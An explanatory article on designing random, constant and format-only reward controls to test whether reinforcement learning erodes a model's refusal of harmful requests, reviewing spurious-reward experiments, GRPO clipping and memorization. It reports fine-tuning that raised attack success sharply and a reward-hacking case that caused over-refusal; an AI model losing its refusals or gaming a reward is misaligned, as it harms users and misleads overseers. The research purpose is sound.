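# Random, constant and format-only reward controls in studies of refusal loss under reinforcement learning

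## Why a safety study of reinforcement learning needs control runs

Companies that build chat assistants train them to decline certain requests, such as instructions for a weapon or help with fraud. Many then train the same model further by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes responses, a program scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores usually measure something other than safety, such as whether code passes its tests, but the model may still refuse fewer harmful requests afterwards. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found this in search agents when a prompt made them search first, in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*. A control run repeats the training with an uninformative or partial reward in place of the real one and keeps everything else the same, which helps establish whether the real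 reward caused the change.

In a hypothetical study, a model refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests before RL on a coding task and 80% afterwards. The coding reward may have caused the drop, since a refusal never passes a unit test and training would therefore select against refusing. But the reward is only one of several things that differ between the two measurements, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

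A change in score after RL may reflect a change in the measurement. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a spurious evaluation prompt raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model, on the MATH-500 problem set by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the scores in RL papers and official or standardized ones, so scores from before training need checking too. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) identify mismatched sampling budgets, different dataset versions and unstable judge models as other possible sources of error. Refusal scores often come from judge models too, and there is little reason to think they are more reliable.

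Even with the measurement held fixed, the optimizer's many updates to the weights can change a model whatever the reward was. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of that same mathematical model by 21.4 percentage points. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, treats the cause of this effect as an open question. Random rewards might therefore change a refusal rate too.

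### From prompt to update

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its scores from an automatic check. The check may compare an answer with a known solution, execute code, or test a constraint such as the output format, to follow the list in Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. A popular algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One round runs as follows:

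1. The training program draws a batch of prompts, here coding problems.
2. The current model, or policy, writes several responses to each prompt. Each response is a rollout, and the responses to one prompt form a group.
3. The checker gives every rollout a reward, commonly 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The program compares each reward with the others in its group and computes an advantage, the number that sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that rollout.
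5. The optimizer takes one or more gradient steps on these rollouts.
6. The updated model writes the responses for the next batch.

*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question and made one update per batch, while other recipes make several. Each round trains on the latest model's outputs, so a chance shift in one round changes the training data for the next.

For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

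$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

If two of eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing rollout gets +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. Mroueh shows that for 0/1 rewards, these two values depend only on the pass rate $p$. A pass gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If seven rollouts produce working programs and the eighth is a refusal, the refusal therefore gets −2.65, the largest penalty possible in a group of eight.

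When all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, the numerator and the denominator are both zero. A small constant in the denominator makes every advantage zero, so this zero-variance group provides no training signal. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, excludes such groups, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) adopts the same filter. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO's advantage compares a response only with others to the same prompt, so a group in which every rollout refuses pushes the model neither toward nor away from refusing.

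The optimizer then maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\frac{u_{i,t}}{G\,|o_i|}\Big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

$$u_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \hat\rho_{i,t}A_i\big),$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probabilities the model assigns to text under those weights. The policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ generated the rollouts. The prompt is $q$, the $i$-th rollout is $o_i$, its length in tokens (word fragments) is $|o_i|$, its $t$-th token is $o_{i,t}$, and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before that token. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and groups. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling time, and $\hat\rho_{i,t}$ is the same ratio after clipping. Each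 token contributes $u_{i,t}$, the smaller of the two products. The constant $\varepsilon$ sets the clipping range, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

Clipping replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit. GRPO inherits it from PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.50 at sampling time. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.60; if it is negative, the objective stops rewarding decreases below 0.40. The probability can still pass these limits because updates on other tokens also change it. Clipping can have a large effect on stability. On simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and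 the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. All ratios equal 1 at the first gradient step after sampling, so clipping has no effect until a later step on the same rollouts.

The factor $1/|o_i|$ is also relevant to a study of refusals, because it gives each token of a short response more weight than each token of a long one, and refusals tend to be short. *DAPO* divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead. If the real run and the control use different divisors, the reward is not the only difference between them.

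The last term, the KL penalty, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The reference is usually the model before RL. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04 and estimated the divergence at each token as $x-\log x-1$, where $x$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The penalty is optional, and the objectives in *DAPO* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which concerns tool use in mathematics, omit it. The choice matters for safety because the penalty pulls the model back towards a starting model that refused harmful requests. Two studies with the same task reward could report different refusal losses only because one set $\beta$ to zero.

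Policy entropy describes how spread out the model's outputs are. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, define it as

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Entropy measures how varied a model's responses are, and at low entropy the model gives nearly the same response every time. RL often lowers entropy, though some training recipes limit the drop with an entropy bonus or, as in *Scaling Up RL*, a higher upper clipping limit. A model that refuses a borderline request in six of ten samples may refuse in all ten or in none after its entropy falls. Its measured refusal rate would then change even though no reward concerned harmful requests.

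### Refusal rate and over-refusal

The refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the model declines. Over-refusal is the share of a fixed set of harmless requests that it declines. A useful harmless set includes questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process.

Neither the refusal rate nor the over-refusal rate means much alone, since a model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate. Suppose the model in the opening example also declined 20% of harmless requests before training (again an invented figure). If over-refusal falls to 5% while the refusal rate falls from 95% to 80%, the model has become more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests. If over-refusal stays at 20% with the same drop in the refusal rate, the loss is specific to harmful requests, which is probably worse.

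Training can also increase refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on safety questions about images and found that a reward based only on output structure strongly favored refusal and caused over-refusal. To guard against this, *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses a verifier to label each response for both safety and refusal, and rewards only responses that meet both the safety and helpfulness criteria for the request.

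In much of the RLVR literature, "refusal" means leaving a factual question unanswered. Tu and colleagues count 480 unattempted questions for DeepSeek-V3 and 81 for DeepSeek-R1, its RL-trained relative. That drop in abstention doesn't show how either model responds to a harmful request, such as one for a bomb recipe. Attack success rate, another common measure, is the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe response. It is not simply 100% minus the refusal rate, because a model can comply with a harmful request and produce something useless.

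### Two explanations and five arms

Under the reward-content explanation, refusal fell because of which responses the reward favored. Some rollouts on coding problems decline or hedge and score 0 while others in their group score 1, so the model learns not to decline, and this carries over to harmful requests. If so, the loss of refusal should disappear when the reward no longer depends on what the response contains, and a reward that favors refusing should raise refusal. The over-refusal in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* fits the second prediction, but it doesn't show that an ordinary coding reward lowers refusal. If the model never declines a coding problem, no group contains a refusal for the reward to penalize, and the effect must be less direct, perhaps through a general habit of attempting whatever the prompt asks.

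The update-process explanation is that refusal is fragile and a long series of updates damages it, whichever rollouts the updates favor. If so, a random reward given as often as the real one should cause a similar loss of refusal. The loss should also grow with drift, meaning the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point on a fixed set of prompts.

Results from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy given answers, give some reason to use control runs. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples, and attack success rose from near 0% to as much as 85.7%. Random examples did about as much damage as examples chosen for how strongly or weakly their gradients conflicted with safety. The refusal signal survived inside the model, but a compliance signal overtook it before the output.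 But every harmless example in such a dataset can demonstrate compliance, so a random selection may teach compliance as well as any other. A random reward in reinforcement learning is a cleaner test because it is assigned without regard to whether a rollout complies or refuses.

Both explanations can be true, each accounting for part of the refusal loss. Separating them requires several experimental conditions, or arms. Each trained arm consists of several runs that differ only in random seed.

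| Arm | What it keeps from the real run | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model (before any RL) | Starting weights, test requests, sampling settings and judge | All RL updates |
| Constant reward: every rollout earns the same | Prompts, sampling, training code and any KL penalty | Differences in reward within a group, so every advantage is zero |
| Matched random reward | The frequency of rewards and their grouping by prompt, hence nonzero advantages; the update settings | Any link between a response's content and its reward |
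| Format-only reward: pays for layout, such as answer tags | The real run's demand for a particular layout | Payment for solving the task |
| Task reward | Everything | Nothing |

All five need the same test conditions to deal with the measurement problem. The control runs also use the same starting model and task prompts as the real run, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that both affect what random rewards do.

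In the invented example of the model whose refusal rate fell from 95% to 80%, refusal might end at 95% under the constant reward and at 84% under the matched random reward. Eleven of the fifteen points would then have been lost under a reward that carried no information, leaving about four for reward content to explain, before any allowance for differences between seeds. If refusal had instead ended at 94% under the random reward, the case for reward content would be much stronger.

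Even then, the coding task itself may not have caused the loss of refusals. Many task rewards also give credit for layout, and a plain refusal usually lacks the required tags, so it fails the format check as well as the unit tests. If the format-only arm also ends near 80%, the reward did matter, but the part that mattered may have been the tag requirement.

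## What models learned from random rewards in experiments of 2025 and 2026

The main evidence on random rewards comes from experiments on mathematics problems. Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on DeepScaleR, a collection of problems with known answers. They varied the rule for which responses earned a reward of 1. Each batch held 64 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, and the optimizer took eight steps on each batch, with no KL penalty. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The table gives the gains over that score in percentage points.

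| Reward | Responses that earn a 1 | Gain at step 150 | Gain at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that match the known answer | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | Those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all responses, by coin toss | 15.6 | 21.4 |
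| Format | Those with a filled-in answer box, right or wrong | 22.0 | 13.8 |

The correct-answer run gained 29.1 points, and the random run gained 21.4 with a reward that carried no information about any answer. That leaves 7.7 points to attribute to the content of the reward. Without the random run, a researcher would credit the correct-answer reward with all 29.1 points.

The ranking of the random and format rewards depends on when training stops. The format reward was 6.4 points ahead of the random reward at step 150 and 7.6 points behind it at step 300. The final figures are averaged over ten steps, but this is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. A safety study that compared these two controls at a single checkpoint could rank either one higher, depending on the checkpoint.

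The incorrect-label run used only the problems on which the majority answer was wrong. It therefore differed from the other runs in its prompts as well as its reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. Shao and colleagues also suggest that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so matching one still requires mostly sound reasoning.

Random rewards with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds, while a probability of zero changed nothing. At 0.001, only about one group in 63 contains a rewarded rollout and so provides any signal.

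A better prompt can produce much of the gain without training. The 49.4% baseline came from Qwen's default prompt, and the untrained model scored between 55.8% and 68.8% under four other prompts. The best of these was the spurious prompt, a passage of placeholder Latin. The random-reward run ended at about 70.8%, two points higher. Chandak and colleagues argue that a claim of improved reasoning should at least beat putting worked examples in the prompt, which also needs no training. This is a fair objection to the mathematical claim, but it matters less for a study of refusal, where the concern is that uninformative updates changed the model's behavior at all.

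### A habit that random rewards strengthened

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in the middle of a solution and then writes out a supposed result, although it cannot run the code. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, supplied the output 10.816653826391969 itself, and gave the correct answer, 3√13.

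Before training, 65% of the model's MATH-500 responses contained code. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. Under most of the rewards, the share with code reached about 90% within 15 steps. Under random rewards it rose more slowly, eventually to 95.6%. Correct-answer rewards also raised the share at first, but it then fell as the model became more accurate in plain language. Runs with similar scores had therefore changed the model in different ways, so refusal studies also have reason to examine more than the final score.

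The extra code probably doesn't account for the whole gain. If 95.6% of responses had contained code and accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, the score would have risen to about 59%, a gain of ten points rather than 21.4. Shao and colleagues instead followed individual problems and found that, averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code.

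They also manipulated the habit directly by making every response open with a sentence about using Python, which raised the untrained model's score to 64.4%. The format reward stopped helping when they combined it with a ban on Python. But the incorrect-label reward raised the MATH-500 score as much with the ban as without it, so other habits must have contributed. Avoiding repetition may be one of them, since a reward for that alone also improved the model. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, concludes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that much of RLVR's effect on these models is to make them use code reasoning more.

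Other model families responded differently. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models, including Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under all four non-random rewards. The Llama and OLMo models barely improved under spurious rewards, and some got worse. The OLMo models improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers.

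Differences in how the models used code explain some of this. Several of the Llama and OLMo models never wrote code, so training had no coding habit to strengthen. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version fine-tuned on example conversations, wrote code in 98% of its responses, but was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without. The format and incorrect-label rewards lowered this model's score, but when a ban on Python was added, they raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively.

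Three models already trained with RL, two from Qwen and one built on Llama, improved little under nearly any reward. Shao and colleagues suspect that the earlier training had already produced the available gains. This matters for refusal because a safety study may well start from such a model.

Shao and colleagues left the mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, from June 2025. In the February 2026 revision, they attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule, which they say can amplify behaviors the model already favors. Other researchers have proposed explanations that depend on what the model had memorized or how capable it was.

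### Leaked test problems as an explanation

MATH-500 was public before Alibaba trained Qwen2.5, so the model's training data may have included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of each problem and checking whether they could write the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. The related Qwen2.5-7B received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and supplied both the missing condition, that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and the right answer, 7. On LiveMathBench, a newer problem set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not reproduce the missing text for any of the problems.

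To test whether this leakage explained the gains, Wu and colleagues wrote a program to generate a new set of arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems under several rewards. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that spurious rewards had only helped the model recall answers it had already memorized.

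The completion test is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500. The training experiment is weaker evidence that memorization caused the gain, because leakage is not the only difference between MATH-500 and RandomCalculation. RandomCalculation problems are strings of arithmetic operations with answers such as 8586.00036544592, so a habit that helps on word problems and geometry may help little on them.

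The June 2025 results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, also fit the leakage account. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, which postdate the model's training data, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each year's test has only 30 questions, though, so one question is worth more than three points on a single attempt.

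Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens. As spurious training went on, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text, question included, rose. In Llama and OLMo models both rose. Yan and colleagues read the Qwen pattern as the growth of a shortcut from particular questions to stored answers, at some cost to the model's general handling of language.

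They then copied activations from the trained model into the original one, one layer at a time, and checked whether the correct answers came back. Recovery stayed high up to layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They place the trigger for recall just before this drop. Scaling certain neurons in this part of the network strengthened or weakened the model's performance on the contaminated problems. They found no comparable recovery pattern in Llama.

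This is good evidence that spurious training can activate recall, but less direct evidence about random rewards, because the perplexity measurements used checkpoints trained on incorrect labels. Yan and colleagues also treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the conclusion. LiveMathBench scores rose slightly, with the same questions improving under correct, incorrect and random rewards. They attribute these gains to more standard formatting and abilities the model already had, rather than to recall.

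Leakage is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Mao and colleagues found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems, which no model could have memorized.

### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help when a model is already accurate. If a fair coin decides whether to reward each of 16 rollouts, a model with 12 correct answers has two wrong ones rewarded on average, while a model with four correct answers has six. Rewarded mistakes therefore do less damage to a stronger model. They report gains from spurious rewards in Qwen-Math, Llama and QwQ (a Qwen reasoning model), in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They argue that contamination can't explain gains across this range of models, and they reject clipping as the direct source of the improvement.

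The number of rewarded mistakes explains why random rewards might harm a strong model less, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model improves, since GRPO also penalizes correct answers that receive the lower random reward. Chen and colleagues' positive results for Llama are also hard to reconcile with the flat or negative ones from Shao and colleagues and from Wu and colleagues. Part of the disagreement may come from the starting models. Chen and colleagues included distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs, so "Llama" may refer to rather different models in these papers.

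Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes degraded it. Oertell and colleagues attribute the gains reported in other studies to algorithmic heuristics and evaluation artifacts.

*Checking the Checkers* studies rewards that are sometimes wrong. It scores a checker by subtracting from 1 both the share of wrong responses it accepts and the share of correct responses it rejects, so a perfect checker scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. In experiments on code generation, models learned when the score was positive, learned nothing when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative. These models therefore learned nothing from coin-toss rewards, in contrast to the 21.4-point gain on MATH-500.

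Tolerance of bad rewards also varied between models. In one experiment that the review describes, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50%, it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where theory predicts only slower learning. These results make it hard to state any general effect of a random reward, though they don't directly contradict the GRPO results, because the runs used PPO and reversed rewards for whole questions.

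### Identical rewards, different checkpoints

In ordinary RL, a stronger model writes better rollouts, so its ability and its training data change together. Mao and colleagues separated the two, working with two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, which are copies saved at different points in its training. One came from the end of pre-training, the long initial phase on mostly web text. The other came from five billion tokens into mid-training, the next phase, which uses more curated and task-focused text.

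Mao and colleagues generated a set of rollouts from each of the two checkpoints, assigned random rewards to them, and trained both checkpoints on both sets. Within each set, the two models received the same responses with the same rewards. The researchers ran each combination 16 times for 500 updates. The table's last column is calculated from the others and shows how much the average depends on a single run.

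| Source of rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Best final accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Mean gain without the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 | about 0.2 |
| End of pre-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 | about 0.4 |
| Mid-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 | about 2.3 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 | about 11.7 |

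The later checkpoint gained more on average from both sets. Both models had been randomly rewarded for exactly the same mistakes, so the account based on rewarded mistakes can't explain the difference by itself, and something about the model being trained must matter too.

The evidence for this is stronger with rollouts from mid-training, where the later checkpoint's advantage is large and not due to a single run. With rollouts from the end of pre-training, one run accounts for almost all of the advantage. It rose by 66.5 points, while the other fifteen gained about 0.4 points on average, hardly more than the earlier checkpoint did.

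The rollouts in this experiment stayed fixed throughout, unlike in normal GRPO, so ordinary training may produce gains of a different size.

Mao and colleagues tested more OLMo checkpoints with ordinary RL. Early in pre-training, even rewards for correct answers did little. Later, correct-answer rewards worked, but random rewards still had little effect. From mid-training on, random rewards produced large gains in some runs. A checkpoint's initial score was a poor predictor of how much it improved. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs under the same correct-answer reward. By analogy, two chat models with equal refusal rates could respond very differently to the same training.

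They call what training can attain from a given starting point its reachability, and define it as

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\ \mathbb{E}_U\big[S(T_B(\theta_0;U))\big].$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting weights, $T$ is a training procedure from a permitted set $\mathcal{T}$, $B$ is the training budget, $U$ is the randomness in training, and $S$ is the task score. The definition averages over random seeds, so mean gains match it more closely than best runs do. Several of the paper's most striking figures, including the 8.5% and 55% above, come from best runs.

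### The effect of the prompt

Mao and colleagues also varied the prompts while holding the model fixed. They trained an OLMo-2-7B checkpoint from later in mid-training with random rewards, replacing every question with random tokens. In one condition they kept the surrounding template, which contained instructions to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line. In the other, they replaced the whole prompt with random tokens. They ran 32 seeds in each condition and tested the trained models on real math problems.

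The checkpoint initially scored 20.5%. With the instruction, the best seed finished at 68.5%, while every score recorded without it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Mao and colleagues report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The 68.5% is again a maximum, and a typical seed may have gained much less. The contrast is still informative because none of the 32 runs without the instruction came close. Plausibly, the instruction leads the model to write something like a worked solution even when there is nothing to solve, and random updates sometimes strengthen that behavior. With random tokens alone, the model has no cue to do this.

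### What this means for a refusal study

All the scores above measure mathematical performance, on open models that are small by current standards. They show that the effect of a random reward depends on the starting model and the prompts, so a control result from one model can't replace a control run on another. They don't show whether random rewards lower refusal, or by how much.

Suppose a team trains a Llama chat model on coding problems and its refusal rate falls by 15 points. The team can determine whether the coding reward caused the drop only by comparing it with a random-reward run from the same Llama checkpoint. If the team relied instead on a published experiment in which random rewards left a Qwen model's refusals intact, it might blame the coding reward for a loss that random updates would also have caused in Llama. It might wrongly rule out the coding reward as the cause if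 the Qwen model had lost its refusals. Shao and colleagues recommend using spurious-reward baselines as diagnostic controls in RL research and testing on several model families.

Even the direction of the effect on refusal is hard to predict. If random rewards tend to strengthen whatever a model already does, training on coding problems should strengthen the habit of attempting the task, since a chat model rarely refuses an ordinary coding problem. That habit might spread to harmful requests. But the model usually refuses harmful requests, and strengthening its existing behavior in general could make those refusals more consistent. The mathematics experiments don't show whether refusals would increase or decrease, because nobody scored these models on harmful requests.

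A model's other behavior can change while its mathematics score stays the same. A chat model may therefore be unstable even if earlier RL has left it no room to improve in mathematics.

Given the prompt results, the random-reward control needs the same system prompt and chat template as the real run, including any instruction to solve the task and put the answer in tags. Otherwise, refusal may stay unchanged in the control only because its prompt lacked the cue that made the random updates effective.

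Variation across seeds is another reason for caution. In one OLMo comparison, a single run out of sixteen accounted for nearly all of the average gain. If refusal varies in the same way, a team that trains only one random-reward control will usually see no change, even though the same procedure occasionally causes a very large one.

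## How an update without information changes a model

A random reward favors no response over another, so on average it ought to leave a model where it started. The proof, which Shao and colleagues give in an appendix, begins with the fact that GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from every reward in the group. The advantages of the $G$ rollouts therefore always sum to zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i=\frac{\sum_{i} r_i-G\bar r}{s}=0.$$

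If every reward comes from a separate toss of the same coin, every rollout's advantage has the same expected value. Because the advantages sum to zero, $\mathbb{E}[A_i]=0$ for each rollout.

Suppose a group has two rollouts, a refusal and a working program, and a separate flip of a fair coin gives each a reward of 0 or 1. Half the time both get the same reward, and both advantages are zero. A quarter of the time only the refusal gets a 1, so its advantage is +1 and the program's is −1. In the remaining quarter the signs are reversed. Each rollout's advantage therefore averages zero. A biased coin changes how often the rewards differ, but when they do, either rollout is equally likely to have the higher one, so the average is still zero.

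A gradient step multiplies each advantage by the direction in weight space that would make the rollout more likely. Since the coin toss doesn't depend on what the rollout contains, the average of this product splits into two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i\,\nabla_\theta\rho_{i,t}]=\mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\rho_{i,t}]=0.$$

Dividing by $s$ doesn't change the balance, because $s$ is the same for every rollout in the group. The factor $1/|o_i|$ doesn't change it either, because a short refusal gets the same extra weight whether the update pushes its probability up or down. The argument depends on the current weights not already reflecting $A_i$. That condition is met when each rollout enters only one gradient step, but not when the optimizer makes several passes over the same rollouts.

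The individual updates are still large. Chen and colleagues calculate that with 16 fair coin tosses the average absolute advantage is about 0.97, so nearly every rollout gets a substantial push one way or the other. These pushes can change the model because clipping removes some and keeps others, and because pushes that cancel on average don't fully cancel within a single run.

### Which gradients clipping removes

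If the advantage $A$ is positive, a token contributes $A\min(\rho,\,1+\varepsilon)$ to the clipped objective. This is constant once the ratio $\rho$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, so the gradient there is zero. If $A$ is negative, the token contributes $A\max(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon)$, and the gradient is zero once $\rho$ is below $1-\varepsilon$.

Under random rewards, positive and negative advantages balance, so $\max(A,0)$ and $\max(-A,0)$ have the same average, $\mu$. Averaging over the coin tosses gives the last column of the table.

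| Ratio $\rho$ | Gradient if $A>0$ | Gradient if $A<0$ | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1-\varepsilon$ | $A\nabla\rho$ | 0 | $+\mu\nabla\rho$, which raises the token's probability |
| Within the range | $A\nabla\rho$ | $A\nabla\rho$ | 0 |
| Above $1+\varepsilon$ | 0 | $A\nabla\rho$ | $-\mu\nabla\rho$, which lowers the token's probability |

On average, clipping bias pushes a token's probability back toward the range around its value at sampling time, but only once the ratio has left that range. *DeepSeekMath* takes one step per batch, so every ratio is still 1 and there is no clipping bias. Shao and colleagues take eight steps per batch, each on different rollouts, so the first seven have already changed the token probabilities in the last set before the optimizer reaches it.

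Shao and colleagues argue that the pull toward the recent past favors common tokens, because the width of the clipping range is proportional to a token's starting probability. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes it down. Clipping does push down a token that starts at 0.02 once its probability passes 0.024.

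The rare token also gets an upward push if its probability falls below 0.016, but the upper limit is slightly closer: 0.18 away on a logarithmic scale, which suits multiplicative changes, compared with 0.22 for the lower limit. A rare token whose probability changes at random will therefore hit the upper limit a little more often. The range moves with the model at every new batch, so small losses for rare tokens could add up over a run.

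The opening words of a refusal are usually rare in responses to coding problems. Clipping would then make such refusals rarer still, even though no reward had penalized them. The same words are common in responses to harmful requests, but a coding dataset contains no such requests, so training on it can affect those responses only through weights that both kinds of prompt share.

### Training runs with and without clipping

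Shao and colleagues removed clipping from random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in three ways. They either disabled it in the loss code, enlarged the mini-batch (the set of rollouts behind one gradient step) to cover the whole batch, or shrank the batch to fit into one mini-batch. The last two methods take only one gradient step per batch, so no ratio can leave the clipping range.

Training ran for up to 650 steps. Accuracy and code reasoning rose reliably only with clipping. The average probability that the model assigned to its own sampled responses also rose with clipping but stayed about level without it.

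The two runs with altered batch sizes are weaker evidence than they seem, because they made only an eighth as many gradient updates and the model might have changed little whether or not clipping matters. Switching clipping off in the code keeps the number of updates the same. Results in those runs varied enormously with the random seed, and some reached high accuracy. So clipping isn't necessary for a gain, though it may make one more reliable.

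Chen and colleagues ran the same comparison with the same learning rate, group size and clipping range, and got the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. In their runs, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

Chen and colleagues also saw gains without clipping in another model. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and accuracy fell sharply. They conclude that clipping keeps training stable but provides no learning signal.

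The prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's official system prompt, while Chen and colleagues used the default prompt of verl, a training library. Mao and colleagues showed that the effect of random rewards can depend strongly on the prompt.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, again with random rewards. Accuracy stayed flat under RLOO, which scores each rollout against the average of the others and doesn't clip, and under REBEL, which fits the change in the relative probability of two responses to the difference in their rewards. It changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, and GRPO improved the model with one seed and damaged it with another.

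They then built a simple problem without a language model, a choice between two options with the same average reward. GRPO drifted toward whichever option was more likely at the start, while a plain policy gradient did not. This supports the idea that GRPO amplifies existing preferences, and neither memorized answers nor a coding habit can explain the result here.

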